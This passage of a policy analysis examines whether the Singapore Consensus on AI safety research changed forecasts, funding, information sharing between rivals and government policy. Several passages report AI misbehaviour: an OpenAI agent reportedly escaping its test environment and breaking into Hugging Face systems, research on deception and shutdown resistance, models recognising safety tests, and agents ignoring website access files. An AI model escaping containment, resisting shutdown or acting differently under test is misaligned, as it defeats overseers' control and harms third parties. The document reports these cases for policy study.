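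The panel did converge on one question. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, members forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in about nine months.

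Both groups had watched AI improve during those months, which probably explains more of the change than any safety research does. The question also concerns the size of AI's effects, which can be good or bad. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The two groups had disagreed sharply about extinction, but they gave similar answers about this much smaller disaster.

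The median expert forecast a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. This suggests that the pace of progress could be a useful crux. The 2023 participants had found most questions about AI capabilities uninformative, but the panel's "rapid" scenario is extreme, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary does not give the superforecasters' medians for this catastrophe, so readers cannot tell from it whether the old gap has closed.

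People can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. In an earlier survey on how AI will change AI research, experts and superforecasters gave similar numbers but disagreed deeply about the reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Such forecasts may diverge again when new evidence supports one line of reasoning over the other.

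The accuracy of short-term forecasts also doesn't favor either side yet. A 2025 check on the 2022 tournament found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Because both groups made the same mistake, neither has much reason to adopt the other's forecast for 2100.

#### The two International AI Safety Reports

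Expert opinion on loss of control also remained divided across two editions of the International AI Safety Report. In the 2025 edition, it ranged from "implausible" to "likely". More than 100 experts contributed to the next edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. That edition again found that views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

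Researchers had published many experiments on deception and resistance to shutdown during that year, but expert opinion did not converge enough to change the description. A smaller change could have gone unnoticed, because "vary widely" is not a measurement. To show whether the range of opinion is shrinking, the same experts would have to give probabilities each year, as the institute's panel members do.

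### When each side finds its own evidence

The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz thinks the hopeful argument is mistaken about what people disagree on. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argued that technical means do not resolve political controversies, even those with a technical basis. One of his examples is the 2000 US presidential election, which was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida. More careful counting could not settle which ballots should count, and the dispute ended with a Supreme Court ruling.

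Sarewitz gave three reasons why research can make a controversy worse. First, nature is so complicated that each side can find legitimate facts that fit its interests and values. Second, different scientific disciplines tend to be associated with different values. In a dispute over genetically modified crops, a plant geneticist may focus on higher yields while an ecologist focuses on what happens when the new genes spread. Third, what people call scientific uncertainty is often a conflict between the disciplines' bodies of knowledge, so more research in each discipline does not remove it.

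AI research could follow the same pattern. Suppose a large study finds that a chatbot gives useful medical advice to millions of people who have no doctor and dangerous advice to a few thousand. Someone who wants faster release will cite the first finding, and someone who wants stricter testing will cite the second. Both would be right, and a larger study would only make their numbers more precise.

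*The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) applies the argument to climate change. It says that after 20 years and $25 billion of US government research, the political controversy was more bitter than ever. But that doesn't show the research caused the bitterness. The article itself mentions partisanship and failed negotiations, and the stakes rose as governments began to consider expensive measures. The research also brought climate scientists much closer to agreement that people are warming the planet, so research can bring experts together even while the public argument gets worse.

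Sarewitz's argument applies best to disputes about how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. It explains less of the gap between Blake and Yael, who gave different answers to a factual question. Their values may have been fairly close. Many of the skeptics in that study considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, because both were "too damn high".

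When people's values differ, Sarewitz wanted them to argue about those values openly instead of expecting science to settle the dispute. Funders of AI safety research could then support work for its practical benefits, such as making a model harder to misuse, without promising that the results will determine how much misuse is tolerable.

### Acid rain and the ozone layer

Two environmental disputes of the 1980s show when research helps. In 1980 the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to study acid rain, which forms when pollution from sources such as coal-fired power plants mixes with moisture in the air. The program ran for ten years and cost more than $500 million.

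The program answered many of the scientific questions. About 4% of the lakes it surveyed in sensitive regions were acidic. Acid rain had harmed red spruce at high elevations but was not destroying forests across the country. Opponents of regulation could cite the low percentage, and supporters could cite the dead lakes. When the program published an interim assessment in 1987, critics accused it of playing down the damage.

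Congress passed strict limits on sulfur dioxide in 1990, before the program had published its full final report. The politics had changed more than the science. President George H. W. Bush wanted a law, whereas Ronald Reagan had called for more research. A senator from Maine, which suffered from acid rain, had replaced one from coal-producing West Virginia as Senate majority leader. The law also let power companies trade pollution permits, which lowered the cost of complying. Surveys of lakes could not settle the main dispute, which was over whether Midwestern power companies and their customers should pay billions of dollars to protect lakes in the Northeast and Canada.

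Research had more influence on the treaty to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third in spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic loss.

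Governments could act early partly because they could agree on the policy without agreeing on the risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, someone who gave the theory only a 1% chance of being right would still expect $36 billion in benefits, so skeptics could accept the cost too.

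Research on the ozone layer changed what CFC manufacturers and governments did. In August and September 1987, scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole, at a cost of about $10 million, and found that ozone fell where a chlorine compound from CFCs rose. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well. Later that month DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrialized countries by 2000.

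The flights tested a shared crux, because the chlorine compound should have been plentiful where ozone was disappearing if CFCs were responsible, but not if winds were. The treaty also required governments to review its limits regularly in light of new scientific assessments. Few proposed tests for loss of control distinguish between rival views so clearly, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration discovered. But the participants did write down, before any results came in, how each result would change their forecasts. Contributors to an AI research agenda could do the same and add which policies each result would lead them to support.

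## Has the agreement changed what is funded, shared or decided?

A research agenda can be useful without settling any argument about risk, as long as funders, laboratories or governments act on it. The best evidence that this has happened would be one of them citing the Singapore Consensus in a decision to do something different from what it was already doing. A decision that only resembles the agenda is much weaker evidence, because the contributors drew their list from work that many laboratories and governments had already begun.

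### Citing the agenda or resembling it

Bengio and colleagues write that Singapore called the 2026 meeting to drive public and private investment in safety research. They report that, a year after the first edition, investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. In their executive summary, introduction and conclusion, they express hopes about funding but name no grant or program that came out of the 2025 edition. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials offered the 2025 edition as a research roadmap for governments and linked it to separate projects, such as OECD indicators that compare AI systems with human abilities, but did not claim that it had started any of them.

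None of this shows an effect on funding, but it doesn't rule one out, since a program officer can take an idea from the list without citing it. Grant records could help. For example, if a foundation that cites the Consensus raised evaluation research from 20% to 30% of its budget, while similar foundations that don't cite it went from 20% to 28%, the Consensus could account for about 2 of the 10 percentage points. It is too early to make this comparison for the 2026 edition, which dates from July, because few grant programs have had time to respond.

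National AI safety institutes work on many of the same problems. Ten of them belong to a network that shares methods for evaluating AI systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. The subject matches the risk assessment area of the Consensus, but the network was formed in 2024, before the first Singapore meeting. The institutes may also have influenced the Consensus, since the 2025 draft drew on the British institute's research agenda, and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed to the 2026 edition.

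A meeting in Washington on April 20 and 21, 2026, is a clearer case of resemblance. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, had asked the National Academies to identify research priorities for securing AI systems. The National Academies' program, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists sessions on modeling threats, securing AI agents, building evaluation frameworks and adapting older security principles such as least privilege. All four also appear in the Singapore texts. Ellen Zegura, who is responsible for the foundation's AI funding strategy, gave opening remarks, so the discussion could well affect grants.

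The agenda does not mention the Singapore Consensus, and none of the 31 people named on it contributed to the 2026 edition. This is evidence against direct influence, but it strengthens the case for the priorities, because the Washington speakers were mostly computer security specialists who had their own reasons for choosing these topics. The 2015 and 2025 lists, by contrast, overlapped partly because the same researchers worked on both. The comparison covers only security, though, and session titles are weak evidence of which projects the participants would fund.

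### What rivals can afford to share

The Consensus might also affect what competitors tell each other. Both editions call some safety work an area of mutual interest, which rivals can share with little disadvantage. The fullest analysis of this idea is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which the 2026 edition cites. Its 22 authors include Bengio and Sören Mindermann, one of the 2026 edition's lead writers.

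A company gains financially from sharing a safety method only if sharing saves it more than it loses in sales. Suppose a serious accident at either of two companies would cause a public backlash that cost each of them $10 billion. One has a safety method that would cut the other's yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. Giving the method away would save the first company 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year on average. If the method also improves the rival's product, the first company still gains from sharing if it loses $30 million in sales, but not if it loses $300 million, even though the safety benefit is the same.

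States have made similar choices. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation on AI safety could do any of four things:

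- advance the most capable AI systems worldwide
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead
- reveal sensitive information about other technology, such as the defenses of a power grid
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

They then apply these criteria to four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | Safer form of cooperation |
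|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's security, or a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Tools that researchers develop in the open, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | A state steers the standard toward its own interests | Standards that write down what all sides already know |
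| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more powerful or harmful systems | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models | Tests on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two kinds easier for rivals to cooperate on than the last two, though they do not advise against cooperating on any of them. Verification is easier because it usually confirms a claim someone has already made. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each state knew in advance how much the others would see.

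Evaluations are harder because evaluators have to get a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests of dangerous capabilities, but it also makes a better product.

Experts agree most about evaluation, but rivals have most reason to keep some of the most urgent tests to themselves. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, tests of hacking and weapons capabilities were among the most promising research areas, and Bengio and colleagues treat both as urgent. Tests for biased content would be safer to share, but the agenda largely leaves them out. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2025 paper when they list "certain" risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, and the word "certain" excludes some of the most urgent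 ones.

The classification is the authors' judgment, and they did not try to measure how much each kind of cooperation would reduce risk. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell which exchanges might be valuable enough to justify some leakage and which might be perfectly safe but achieve little. The paper uses the United States and China as its main case, but none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Chinese officials might consider inspections of their data centers far more sensitive than a shared set of test questions.

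### What companies and states have shared

The clearest examples of sharing come from allies. Bucknall and colleagues describe a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British institutes, and a pilot test by the wider network, which does not include China, using British and Singaporean software. Both took place before the first Singapore meeting, so the Consensus cannot have prompted them.

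American and Chinese researchers cooperate much more than their governments do. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most have had no foreign co-author. The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 they agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. AI came up again during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). Such talks may later make technical exchange possible, but they are not yet an exchange of research.

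Companies have shared safety findings inconsistently. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. In 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, they nearly reached a deal to stress-test each other's public models. Each has also reported problems with its own models. Anthropic described how attackers had used its models to automate cyberattacks, and in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or worrying model behavior. Competitors can learn from these reports, but each company decides what to include in its own.

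Outside evaluators could reduce that control. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for independent organizations to work inside AI companies and assess their systems. More than 100 researchers and practitioners replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or be paid according to what they find. They also asked companies to bring in several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

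The Singapore Consensus recommends technical ways to give evaluators access to a model without letting them copy it. The letter deals with a different obstacle, which is that an evaluator's report is not trustworthy if the company can edit it, even when access to the model is secure.

### When the method exists but nobody uses it

Although their document is meant to promote research, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods". They write that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and ways of holding developers accountable. An agenda could therefore achieve its research goals while the incidents continue.

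Fake sexual images are one example. Bengio and colleagues report that some commercial services lacked effective safeguards against them, although researchers already had methods for reducing the problem. They also say that the largest barrier to labeling AI-generated content is getting companies to adopt common standards and build them into their products. Some popular AI agents ignore the files in which website owners tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, although making an agent follow these files requires no scientific breakthrough.

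In a hypothetical case, a filter costs a company $2 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm, almost all of it to other people. Without the filter, the company would lose only $500,000 in sales, so it has no financial reason to install it, even if researchers halve the cost to $1 million. If a court or regulator makes the company pay for 5% of the harm, its losses without the filter rise to $3 million, and the filter is worth buying even at the original $2 million.

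Research can substitute for stronger incentives if it lowers the safeguard's cost enough, which in this example means below $500,000. Courts can also use research to see what a responsible company could have done. Both are reasons to keep funding work on familiar harms, but developers may still not use the results.

It is hard to tell how widely the admission applies, because Bengio and colleagues do not say what share of incidents was preventable, and a safeguard can look obvious only after an accident. The point is persuasive for fake sexual images, where the safeguards are fairly mature, but much less so for models that recognize safety tests, because nobody has a reliable remedy for that.

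*Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers have long known how to isolate software and limit its permissions, but investigators would need the technical details to determine whether OpenAI neglected a known precaution or the agent defeated a sound one. Neglect would call for better enforcement, while the defeat of a sound precaution would call for more research.

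### The dispute over pace

The agreement on research does not extend to how fast AI should advance. The 2026 contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most advanced models. Others work for ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio and Russell, who sit on the Singapore steering committee, both signed it. Supporters of the statement see successful safety research as one condition for lifting the ban, while developers can use the same research to keep releasing models in the meantime.

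The companies' leaders moved closer to the campaigners in 2026 but did not join them. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed that governments be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

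All of these positions except Sacks's depend on research that the 2026 edition recommends. To enforce a ban, a 90-day wait or a limit on training, a government would need to know how much computing a developer was using and how much of its research AI systems were doing. Bengio and colleagues recommend studying both. But people could still disagree about what the results justify. If AI were found to do 70% of the work of building its successor, a campaigner could cite the figure as grounds for a ban, Amodei as grounds for a wait, and another developer could call it an impressive gain in productivity.

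The text comes close to the dispute only once, when Bengio and colleagues write that racing to build powerful AI may harm everyone's interests "if it involves cutting corners on risk management". People on both sides can accept that sentence because of the "if". A campaigner may believe that anyone building superintelligence today is cutting corners by definition, while a developer may believe its own safety process is adequate.

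The contributors do not necessarily share their employers' positions. Most of the public argument took place after the May meeting, so it would be unfair to fault the text for not answering proposals that Amodei made in the fall. The contributors' cooperation on a research agenda did not commit any of their organizations to a view on how fast AI should be developed, and there is no sign that it caused the companies' later calls for a slowdown.

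People close to the Consensus in Singapore also disagree about slowing AI development. Miro Plueckebaum of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a contributor to the 2026 edition, published an op-ed in The Business Times on September 21 headlined "Pacing AI development is possible." Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stand to make. At a separate event, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), Balakrishnan rejected even "just putting the brakes on AI" but warned that loss of control was "a very real risk".

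### Singapore's own move into policy

Singapore's government went beyond the research agenda in its speech at the United Nations. Balakrishnan said that countries should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for cooperation, like the UN convention on climate change. Governments can work out more detailed obligations later.

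Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set common technical standards for AI, modelled on the agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. The headline's "proposes" is a little strong, since he presented the convention as one option among several and offered no treaty text. But his suggestions were a political step outside the scope of the Singapore Consensus, which describes itself as "not a policy document".

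Singapore had joined more than 20 countries and the European Union that same week in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Garekar reports that it calls for binding international government oversight of the most advanced models instead of self-regulation by companies. Balakrishnan wanted countries without advanced models to have a meaningful say as well. The research agenda did not settle either matter.

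Another minister, Tan Kiat How, described a narrower approach on September 24. Lee reports that Tan thought countries could agree on how to evaluate models, how to report incidents and when to require extra safeguards, though he did not want every country to regulate AI in the same way. Agreement on evaluation and reporting would build directly on the Consensus, but to agree on safeguards, governments would have to choose the risk thresholds that the contributors had left open.

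The policy that most closely matches the research agenda is an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed on October 28 at an online meeting of leaders from the countries behind the declaration. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then look for secure ways to exchange it, and consider a wider system only after testing what works.

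Wong compared the plan to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Both editions of the Consensus make the same comparison, and Bucknall and colleagues had recommended a common definition of an AI incident as a starting point. This is the most plausible case of influence because Singapore's government organized the meetings that produced the Consensus. The shared comparison doesn't prove influence, though, since aviation is an obvious model for anyone who wants companies to report their failures.

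The pilot could fill a real gap. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, and that a near miss may not trigger any existing duty to report. Even a small group of countries would have to settle difficult details, such as whether an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment belongs in the same category as one that succeeds. Many of the most important reports would also have to come from companies in the United States and China. But if each report recorded which known safeguards were missing, researchers could count how many incidents existing methods could have prevented.
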